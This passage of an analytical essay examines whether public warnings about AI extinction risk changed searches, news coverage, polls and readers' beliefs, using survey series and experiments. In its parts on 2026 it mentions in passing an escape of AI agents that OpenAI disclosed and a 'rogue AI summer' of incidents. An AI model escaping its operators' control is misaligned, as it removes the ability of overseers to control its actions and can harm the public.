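| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (+0.06 to +0.49) | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to +0.39) | +0.5 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 (−0.24 to +0.13) | +0.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
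| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |

The interval includes zero for ten of the 14 subjects. Among the other four, interest in extinction appears to have increased searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and reduced searches for copyright and AI ethics. Yet copyright searches rose more than any others after the spring. According to Grunewald's model, something else raised them, and they would have risen further if people had been less interested in extinction.

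Grunewald called this weak evidence, because his model probably leaves out causes that affect both kinds of interest. For example, a Senate hearing at which members ask about both extinction and discrimination sends people to look up both. That would push *b* upwards and could hide a real distraction. Interest in copyright also had other causes that spring, including two events described in Corzo's review, a viral song from mid-April with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd and a screenwriters' strike in which AI was a point of contention. Since these stories coincided with the warnings about extinction, they too would push *b* upwards, and the true displacement of copyright could be larger than 0.3. If lawsuits from authors drove copyright searches later in the year, when extinction had faded from the news, they would push *b* downwards, and the model would show a displacement that never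 happened.

General interest in AI is also hard to measure, because a search index captures only part of it. Some of what the index misses will be counted in *b*. Since ChatGPT raised interest in nearly every AI topic, this error probably makes attention to extinction look more helpful to other subjects than it was. The analysis would also miss any distraction from those subjects that took a year to develop.

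As a check, Grunewald applied the model to people who warn about extinction, who should gain from interest in it. The estimated gain was 0.3 for Stuart Russell, 0.2 for Max Tegmark and only 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, although Yudkowsky's article in Time was one of the main events of that spring. If the method barely detects an effect on Yudkowsky, its failure to find one on Buolamwini is weak evidence that there was none.

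His other evidence, which does not depend on the model, is that critics of the industry kept gaining Twitter followers after the spring of 2023, apparently faster than before. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender each saw a sudden jump around the time that extinction was in the news. One likely reason is that reporters covering the warnings needed an opposing view. If so, the statements gave their opponents a larger audience, though people who follow a dispute about extinction may not be interested in algorithmic bias.

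Grants to organisations that work on present harms also grew. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on efforts of this kind. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, as Grunewald noted, so some of this money may reflect decisions made before the statements. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they don't show whether the sums would have been larger in a year without talk of extinction. The same is true of the follower numbers.

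### Warnings without a product launch

Both of the 2023 statements came out during a rush of new AI products, so the later statements offer a partial check on whether coverage depended on those products. The Statement on Superintelligence came out in October 2025, when there was no release on the scale of GPT-4. The Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post all covered it, according to a list from the Future of Life Institute. Journalists will evidently report a warning without a new AI system to prompt it, which counts against the strictest version of the sceptics' view. The faith leaders and artists among the signatories may have helped. But an organiser's list of outlets doesn't show how many more articles than normal appeared or how long the interest lasted. Daily counts of articles containing "superintelligence" for the weeks around 22 October would show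 both.

The employees' letter of July 2026 also drew immediate coverage. Stan (2026) published *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* late the same evening. This time the competing explanation for the coverage was an accident, the escape of AI agents that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. A caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the letter as a call for a slowdown "after extensive OpenAI security incident". The article was a CNN wire story on a Los Angeles station's site, and a count of links would include such a story once for every station that carried it. A search for "extinction" might miss the event altogether, because the word does not appear in the statement that employees signed in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the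 resulting systems".

Six weeks later, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew far more attention. PBS News Hour reported more than 70 million views on 9 September, a day after the post appeared, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million by the following afternoon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the turning point as a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. View counts on X don't measure how many people saw the post, and the attention had other possible causes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was new that week, and Mink (2026), in *An Anthropic exit becomes an extinction debate*, invited readers to share what they had built with it.

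Axios wrote that an online panic had begun when "millions discovered" that leading AI researchers debate and calculate the risk of extinction. If that is even roughly right, millions of people seem to have missed or forgotten that the heads of the leading labs had signed a statement about this risk more than three years earlier. Hinton's exit in 2023 and Coxon's in 2026 both drew more attention than the signed statements nearest to them, perhaps because a person giving up a job makes a better story than a list of names. Most resignations, however, get little attention.

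The next warning's effect on searches will be harder to measure in the United States. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported that American searches for "super intelligence" tripled in October 2026. They rose because the Trump administration decided to use the phrase as its name for AI in general, so a rise in US searches for it no longer indicates worry about machines that outperform humans. The term may still be usable in the rest of the world, where the new name has not caught on.

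## What the polls show before and after

Before any of the five statements came out, many Americans were already worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In late January 2023, two months before the pause letter, interviewers for the Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 adults by telephone how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Fifty-five percent were at least somewhat worried, up from 44 percent of the 1,005 people Monmouth interviewed in April 2015. ChatGPT had been out for two months by the 2023 poll, and 60 percent of respondents had heard of programs like it. But people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. The polls were nearly eight years apart, so much of the increase could have come before ChatGPT.

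In a Reuters/Ipsos survey released on 17 May 2023, 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI could threaten civilisation (Daily Maverick, *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans*, 2023), while 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure (The Hill, *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cited this poll in its press release. The poll came out 13 days before the CAIS statement, so the statement cannot have caused the result, but the pause letter, published seven weeks before the poll, may have contributed to it.

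These percentages depend heavily on the question. In April 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities estimated that 4 percent of Americans considered AI the single most likely cause of human extinction, and that 9 percent thought it at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The same month the polling company YouGov found 46 percent concerned that AI would end the human race. The pattern by age can also reverse between polls. In Monmouth's telephone poll, 61 percent of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46 percent of those under 35. In YouGov's online poll ten weeks later, 60 percent of people under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 percent of those over 64. A difference between two pollsters' figures is therefore weak evidence that opinion changed, and measuring change requires the same pollster to ask the same question again.

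### April to June 2023

Rethink Priorities came closest to polling just before and just after a statement. It surveyed 2,444 American adults in mid-April 2023 (its report gives both the 14th and the 21st as the date) and 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, three or four days after the CAIS statement. Both times it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. The share answering "not at all" fell from 27 to 24 percent, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21 to 24 percent.

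To sum up the change across all the answers, Rethink used a measure called the probability of superiority. Imagine pairing every June respondent with every April respondent and checking who worries more in each pair:

probability of superiority = (pairs where the June respondent worries more + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Rethink estimated a 52 percent chance that a randomly chosen June respondent was more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, with ties counted as half. If worry had not changed, the figure would be 50 percent. The estimate can be checked roughly against the published percentages by putting everyone who worried "a lot" or more in one group. The June respondent then worries more in about 36.6 percent of pairs, the April respondent worries more in 31.5 percent, and the remaining 31.9 percent are ties. Adding half the ties to the June share gives 52.5 percent.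 Knowing how worried two people were, one from each poll, would therefore barely help someone guess which of them answered in June.

The change is also close to what chance could produce. With two simple random samples of this size, a gap of up to about 2.5 points on the "not at all" answer would be unremarkable, and Rethink used a statistically adjusted online panel, which adds uncertainty. Rethink concluded that any difference was small and possibly negligible.

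The six or seven weeks between the polls also included Hinton's departure from Google, the Senate hearing with Altman and OpenAI's proposal for an international agency. Those events probably raised worry if they had any effect at all, so the total change is a rough upper limit on the CAIS statement's effect. In its first days, the statement probably added no more than three or four points to the share of Americans who worried about AI from day to day.

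That limit applies to a narrow outcome, since a person can come to believe that extinction is possible without worrying about AI day to day. Rethink asked about extinction in both surveys, but the answers cannot be compared. The April survey offered verbal categories for the next 10 and 50 years, while the June survey asked for a percentage chance by 2100.

The comparison cannot show whether the pause letter changed opinion, because the April survey came more than two weeks after the letter reached the press. Any alarm the letter caused would already be part of the April figures.

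### Agreement with the CAIS statement

In the same June survey, Rethink showed respondents the CAIS sentence and estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. When Rethink asked about support instead of agreement, 58 percent were in favour and 22 percent against. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a survey of 2,000 adult citizens from 1 to 5 June, 55 percent agreed, 18 percent disagreed and 27 percent were not sure. The "not sure" option probably explains why fewer people took either side. Among those who did, about 75 percent agreed in YouGov's survey and 69 percent in Rethink's.

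Neither figure measures the statement's effect on opinion. Most respondents might have agreed with the same 22 words even if the Center for AI Safety had never published them. They did not need to have heard of the statement, or to know who had signed it, to think that preventing extinction sounds like a good idea. Without a poll on the same sentence from before 30 May, there is no way to know whether publication made people more inclined to agree with it.

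People could also agree with the statement without strongly believing that AI will kill everyone. Rethink's respondents put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 26 percent on average, but a minority with very high estimates raised that average. Half of the public would say 15 percent or less, the most common answer was about 1 percent, and an estimated 13 percent of people would answer exactly zero. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could reasonably call reducing that risk a global priority. The agreement figures can still help a politician judge whether the position is safe to hold, but they don't show whether the statement made it safe.

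### Ten points in Britain

YouGov's British tracker shows a much larger jump. Respondents choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 5 percent chose robots or artificial intelligence in 2016, and 7 percent did in February 2022. In June 2023, about a week after the CAIS statement, 17 percent did (YouGov 2023). The 2022 survey had 1,747 respondents (YouGov 2022), and with samples of that size a 10-point increase is far too large to be chance.

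The two surveys don't establish that the CAIS statement caused the increase, even though it was about extinction and was the most recent big event. The surveys were about 16 months apart, and the statement was public for only the last week or so of that time. Earlier events in the interval included the release of ChatGPT and Hinton's resignation. YouGov mentioned both ChatGPT and the CAIS statement when it explained the increase.

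The earlier trend accounts for very little. A rise of two points in roughly five and a half years would add only about half a point in 16 months. That leaves some nine and a half points for everything that happened in between. Two invented histories show why the survey cannot divide them up:

| | AI news did most of the work | The CAIS statement did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 (measured) | 7% | 7% |
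| Late May 2023 (invented) | 16% | 9% |
| June 2023 (measured) | 17% | 17% |
| Effect of the CAIS statement | 1 point | 8 points |

Both histories fit YouGov's figures. Only a survey in the last week of May could have distinguished between them, and the tracker has no reading from that week.

Other polls make the left-hand column more believable. Monmouth's 55 percent and Reuters/Ipsos's 61 percent show that many Americans were already worried before the CAIS statement, and Rethink found hardly any change in daily worry around the time it came out. The right-hand column could be correct only if Britons reacted far more strongly than Americans, or if a statement that barely affected daily worry greatly changed people's views on extinction. There is no evidence for either possibility.

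The two causes may also have worked together. If the CAIS statement had come out in 2021, most newspapers would probably have ignored it, and readers who had never used a chatbot might have thought it absurd. If ChatGPT made people receptive and the statement then gave them a specific fear, some of the 10 points are due to both, and there is no correct way to divide those points between them, even with daily surveys.

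Answers about nuclear war in the same tracker are a useful warning against matching a rise to a text. Early in 2022, YouGov reported that 43 percent of Britons considered nuclear war a likely cause of extinction. By June 2023 it was 55 percent. The CAIS sentence mentions nuclear war too, but nobody would credit the Center for AI Safety with that increase when Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime. (YouGov's June article calls AI the only category to have grown in 15 months, so most of the nuclear increase may have come within weeks of the invasion.)

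The share of Britons who told YouGov that the government should make contingency plans for robots and AI rose from 27 percent in 2016 to 44 percent in February 2022 and 64 percent in June 2023. Nearly half of that growth came before ChatGPT and the two statements of 2023, although the share grew faster afterwards. Britons also ranked AI higher among the possible causes of human extinction, but the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at around 10 percent.

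### Americans on the end of the human race

YouGov's polls form the longest American series on extinction, asking people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI might wipe out humanity. The series begins with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, and by the spring of 2026 it extended to *AI* (2026). MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the December 2024 figure, and YouGov (2025) reported the next two.

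| Date of survey | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Statements since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Pause letter, five days earlier |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | None |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | CAIS statement |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | None |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | None |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | None |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | Red-lines call, Statement on Superintelligence |

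There is no known reading from before the pause letter. YouGov's first survey also asked about the six-month pause, which suggests that the letter prompted the series. We therefore cannot tell from the series whether concern in March 2023 was 30 percent or already 46 percent.

Critics complained that the 3 April survey had primed respondents to be pessimistic, because YouGov mentioned the letter's "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. In response, YouGov ran a second survey within days. It moved the question about a pause later, had respondents first consider human extinction in general, and let them answer that it was impossible for AI to cause it. The result was again 46 percent. Reading about the letter just before the question had evidently not inflated the answers by much, though both surveys came after at least five days of news about the letter.

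Rethink Priorities had a different complaint, that "concerned" is ambiguous. One respondent may mean that extinction is likely, another that it would be terrible, and a third that the thought keeps them awake. This makes the reported level of concern hard to interpret, but it matters less for changes over time, as long as the mix of interpretations stays the same.

Concern fell from 46 percent in April 2023, before the CAIS statement, to 43 percent in YouGov's November survey, after it. The share who were not at all concerned rose from 17 to 23 percent. Concern could have risen in June and faded by the autumn, as searches for extinction did, but the series shows no lasting increase. Nor do these figures show that the statement reduced concern, since some people may have relaxed after six months of using chatbots without disaster.

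By December 2024 concern had dropped to 36 percent. It was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June, with no extinction-risk statement in between. Each survey had about 1,100 respondents, and YouGov reports margins of error of around four points. A change of more than about five and a half points is therefore unlikely to be chance, so the six-point rise from March to June is probably real. Opinion can apparently move this much without a statement, so a similar rise after one would be weak evidence that the statement caused it.

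The red-lines call and the Statement on Superintelligence both came out before the spring 2026 survey, in which concern was 45 percent. That is two points higher than in June 2025, a difference well within the range of chance. Surveys this small could easily miss an effect of four points.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Another survey that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In May 2023, Trump voters had been the more worried group, with 70 percent telling Reuters and Ipsos that AI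 could threaten humanity, compared with 60 percent of Biden voters.

Warnings alone are a poor explanation for this. They reached both liberals and conservatives, and in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the CAIS statement, liberals were no more concerned than conservatives. Party politics seems a likelier cause, since a Republican administration later took up AI as its own project and its advisers dismissed talk of extinction. Perhaps liberals became more willing to believe warnings, including those from 2023, once they distrusted the people who rejected them.

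### Extinction and the other harms of AI

In YouGov's surveys, concern about AI's other harms did not fall as concern about extinction rose. Such a fall would have been the clearest sign that warnings of extinction had distracted the public. From March to June 2025, concern about extinction rose from 37 to 43 percent, while the share of Americans very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent. The shares very concerned about dependence on technology and about the loss of human creativity also rose by five points each. In the spring of 2026, all three shares were within a point of their June 2025 levels.

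The share of American workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI barely changed. It was 35 percent in July 2023 and March 2024, 34 percent in August 2024, 35 percent in June 2025 and 36 percent in spring 2026. Over the same period, concern about extinction fell by several points and then recovered. If concern about one risk displaced concern about the other, concern about jobs should have risen in 2024 and fallen in 2025.

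Monmouth's polls show a similar pattern over a longer period. Worry about extinction grew by 11 points between 2015 and January 2023, but the share of Americans who expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy barely changed, from 72 to 73 percent.

These results don't completely rule out distraction. New AI systems and scandals can increase every kind of concern at once, as they did with searches, and concern about deepfakes might have risen by eight points instead of five if nobody had been talking about extinction. The surveys also provide the least evidence about algorithmic bias, the harm many of the critics had in mind. YouGov's 2026 survey asked about 15 possible results of AI, and the reinforcement of societal biases ranked last, with 37 percent very concerned. Distraction could explain the low ranking, but so could a public that never thought much about algorithmic bias.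 Telling which would require earlier responses to the same question.

### General concern about AI

American opinion changed most sharply on a question that does not mention extinction. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists every result.

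| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Americans' concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. It was almost flat before that period and for the three years after it. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but that does not affect the 14-point rise. The latest survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points.

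Both 2023 statements fall within that period, so the figures are at least compatible with the organisers' account. But the December survey took place only two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people had not yet tried it. Nearly all of the public's first experience of chatbots therefore came between the two surveys, as did reports of students cheating, artists protesting and offices preparing to cut staff. Any of these could have led someone to join the 52 percent without thinking about extinction. Pew's figures have the same weakness as the British tracker, over an interval half as long.

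The long plateau afterwards is easier to interpret. The red-lines call and the Statement on Superintelligence came out between the surveys of June 2025 and June 2026, and the share of people more concerned than excited went from 50 to 52 percent. But the question can't measure whether people already in that group became even more concerned.

Answers to a Quinnipiac University question changed when answers to Pew's did not. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53 percent six months later. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the escape of OpenAI's agents and Coxon's resignation all came between the two 2026 polls, and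 together they did not noticeably change how people expected AI to affect their own lives.

The September poll also found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is far above YouGov's 45 percent in the spring, but much of the gap may come from how the questions were asked. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to accept than AI causing the end of the human race. Only about 2 percent of its respondents gave no opinion, while 18 percent of YouGov's chose "not sure". Quinnipiac had no earlier reading, so it is unclear how much of this concern was new. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry that month, during a week with many warnings about AI.

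### Naming AI without a prompt

When a pollster asks about AI and extinction in the same sentence, respondents do not have to make the connection themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that follows public awareness of such risks, instead asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results for samples of 300 people:

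| Date of survey | Named AI | Statements since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | Pause letter |
| April 2024 | 15% | CAIS statement |
| December 2025 | 24% | Red-lines call, Statement on Superintelligence |
| After the summer of 2026 | 34% | "Pacing the Frontier" |

The smallest increase, three points, came in the year that included the CAIS statement, and with samples of 300 it could easily be due to chance. The five-point increase between December 2022 and April 2023 is just beyond what chance would usually produce. The pause letter and the rapid spread of ChatGPT both fell within those four months. The later increases of nine and ten points are less likely to be due to chance.

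The Observatory suggests that the latest rise may be due to AI progress and a "rogue AI summer" that drew heavy media attention. The phrase presumably refers to incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents. Organisations that try to raise awareness, as the Observatory does, often credit campaigns like their own, so its focus on events is notable. But the media attention also included the employees' letter and Coxon's post, and the Observatory has no data to separate the effect of these warnings from that of the incidents that prompted them.

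The level is much less reliable than the trend. Otto, who reported the surveys for the Observatory, called the method rough and said that some participants did not take every question seriously. The participants come from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money, and a few hundred of its users do not represent the US population. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave 1,128 Americans a list of possible causes of extinction, and 16 percent included AI among their three choices. Four months later, the Observatory reported that 24 percent of its participants named AI without seeing a list. People normally mention AI less often when they have to think of it themselves, so the Observatory's participants were probably more aware of AI risk than the general public.

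British surveys show how much offering a list of answers can affect the results. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults an open question like the Observatory's and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 9 percent of Britons would name AI. A year earlier, 17 percent had picked AI from YouGov's list. Nearly all of Rethink's respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's gave about two on average, which should have made the open-question figure higher. The figure for climate change was higher, with 58 percent naming it unprompted and 38 percent choosing it from the list.

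Rethink tentatively suggested that people may not think of extinction from AI until they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but feel it is too silly to write down. If embarrassment is the reason, the gap between open and listed answers would roughly measure people's reluctance to voice a fear they already had, which Tegmark said the pause letter had overcome.

Rethink's American survey of April 2023 shows a faint sign of such reluctance. Nine percent of the public thought extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, but people guessed on average that 18 percent of other Americans thought so. Respondents who hide an embarrassing belief may still attribute it to others. But people are also bad at guessing percentages, and Rethink could not tell which explanation was right. A better test would give one random half of a large sample the open question and the other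 half the list, both before and after a statement. If the statement made the fear less embarrassing to admit, the open answers should rise towards the listed ones, even if the listed ones did not change.

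## What reading a warning does to people's beliefs

Reading about extinction risk makes people take it slightly more seriously, at least for a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments on 10,800 people. They used Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses before collecting any answers, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

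In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about harms AI already causes, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

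In Study 1, the researchers asked participants how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They later worried that this "capability" measure mixed up two judgements, since people might give a high rating to an outcome they thought likely or to one they thought serious. In Study 2, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

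| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | P value | P value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
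| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stay where they were. The increase on the ten-point scale was about half as large relative to the length of the scale. Respondents still considered AI less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than of causing present harms, and thought the catastrophe less likely.

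Part of the increase may come from reading anything about AI, because the control group read nothing. But both groups had already lived through more than a year of news about the risk of extinction from AI, which would narrow the gap between them.

### Did readers care less about present harms?

The answer depends on how much weight to give the last two columns of the table. A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the P value is below 0.05, so when there is no effect, they can expect a false positive in about one of every 20 tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so they could have expected three or four significant results even if the headlines had no effect at all. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would have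 been about 97 percent.

The simplest correction multiplies each P value by the number of tests. Study 3 had 24 hypotheses, so a P value of 0.04 would become 0.96. Hoes and Gilardi give 0.25 instead, which means they used a gentler method. Their figures fit a common one that limits the share of false alarms among the significant results. It multiplies the smallest P value by the full number of tests, the second smallest by half that number, the third smallest by a third of it, and so on. If 0.04 were the fourth smallest of the 24, it would become:

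0.04 × 24 ÷ 4 = 0.24

Only three of the ten effects in the table are significant after correction. Two are the increases in AI's perceived capability for catastrophe, measured on the five-point scale. The third is an increase in its perceived capability for present harms in Study 1, which is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

The best evidence for distraction comes from Study 2, where reading about extinction lowered people's ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42. That drop was larger than the 0.31 by which the same kind of headlines raised belief in catastrophe on a ten-point scale. Its corrected P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold, but that threshold is a convention, and 0.051 is hardly weaker evidence than 0.049. If Hoes and Gilardi had stopped after Study 2, it would have been reasonable to suspect some distraction.

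Study 3 is the main reason for doubt. In that study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.11 higher. The P value implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which includes a small drop but excludes one of 0.42. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British, and everyone in Study 3 was American. If the headlines distracted only Britons, Study 3 could not have detected the effect.

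Even if the drop in impact ratings was real, readers may not have become less concerned overall. In Study 2 they also rated present harms 0.36 points more likely, although that effect did not survive the correction either. Someone who would have rated present harms 7 for likelihood and 7 for impact would rate them about 7.4 and 6.6 after reading the headlines. The product of the two ratings, a crude measure of expected harm, would barely change, from 49 to 48. Perhaps a biased hiring program seems less serious when compared with human extinction, but no less likely.

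The meaning of the impact ratings is also unclear. In Study 3, respondents rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms. Taken literally, these ratings mean that respondents considered the loss of humanity no more significant than misinformation. They probably used the scale more loosely than that, so a change of 0.42 on it is hard to interpret.

One commentator treated the experiments as conclusive, writing in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, a more careful claim that fits the data better. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI that seems human, counts the experiments as evidence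 against distraction in individuals but describes the question as still open for funding, regulation and institutional agendas.

### A frightening article and a hopeful one

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an experiment for an Oxford master's degree that used whole articles rather than five headlines. It randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article about the catastrophes advanced AI could cause through misuse or loss of control. The first article covered only the dangers, the second emphasised promising work to prevent them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

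The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most and the hopeful one least. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9 percent of those who read the frightening article rated extinction risk a 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who rated it a 1 was a third as large as in the control group. Most readers still chose ratings in the middle, and an average may not show these changes at the ends of the scale.

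This result counts against the idea, drawn from terror management theory, that people reject messages that remind them of death. But readers also found the frightening article less credible than the others, which gives the theory some support. In Johanna's analysis, fear raised perceived risk, while the lower credibility limited the increase. That explanation is less certain than the main result, because people who already took the danger seriously may have been the ones who felt afraid. Johanna also tested only one article of each kind, so the articles may have differed in persuasiveness for reasons unrelated to emotion. Johanna acknowledged testing too many things without robust hypotheses.

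### Asking the same people twice

The Existential Risk Observatory tested news articles and videos that the public could have come across. For its first study, Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and then gave a new estimate. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

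In April 2023 the Observatory surveyed another 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items, and added a question about concern, rated from 0 to 10. One item was Yudkowsky's article in Time, which he had written weeks earlier in reply to the pause letter.

| Item | Rise in average concern (0–10) | Rise in average extinction estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 1.5 | about 8 |
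| CNN | 1.5 | 9 |
| CNBC | 1.3 | 9 |
| Time, by Yudkowsky | 1.3 | 11 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | 1.3 | about 4 |
| Fox News article | 0.9 | about 4 |
| Fox News video | 0.7 | about 8 |

Measured against the length of the scale, these increases in concern are as large as the effects of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines or up to twice as large. Complete articles and videos should have more effect than headlines. But the Observatory had no control group, so its figures combine two things:

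measured rise = effect of the item + effect of answering the same question twice

The second term could be large because participants may guess which answer the researchers hope for or think harder the second time they answer. A larger sample would not remove either influence.

Answering the same questions twice can itself change people's answers. Researchers usually correct for this by giving a random half of the participants something else to read, then subtracting that group's change from the change in the group that read the warning. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses this kind of design. It compares people's views before and after they read one of several packets of articles about AI, including a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks to society. Because everyone answers twice, the effect of repetition should be similar in every group and largely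 cancel out when the groups are compared.

The Observatory's other measure has an additional problem. Participants listed three possible causes of human extinction before and after the item, and the Observatory counted how many mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up their list. On average, 40 percent did so in the first study. Someone who has just watched a video about AI will easily think of AI, whatever they believe about it. The count also ignores people who moved AI down. If a fifth of participants had moved it up and a fifth down purely by chance, the Observatory would have reported that awareness increased in 20 percent of them.

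The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80 percent of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55 and 62 percent for the two Fox News items. On the list measure, awareness increased in 52 percent of participants who read the Economist article and about 30 percent of those who saw a Fox item. Chance could account for most of that gap, since it would have put about 19 points between the highest and lowest groups of 50 even if all seven items had been equally effective. Both Fox items also came last for concern, so the outlet may still matter. The finding might not apply to the wider public, though. A commenter on the Observatory's first study warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and such people could be expected to distrust Fox.

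### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the opinions of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event.

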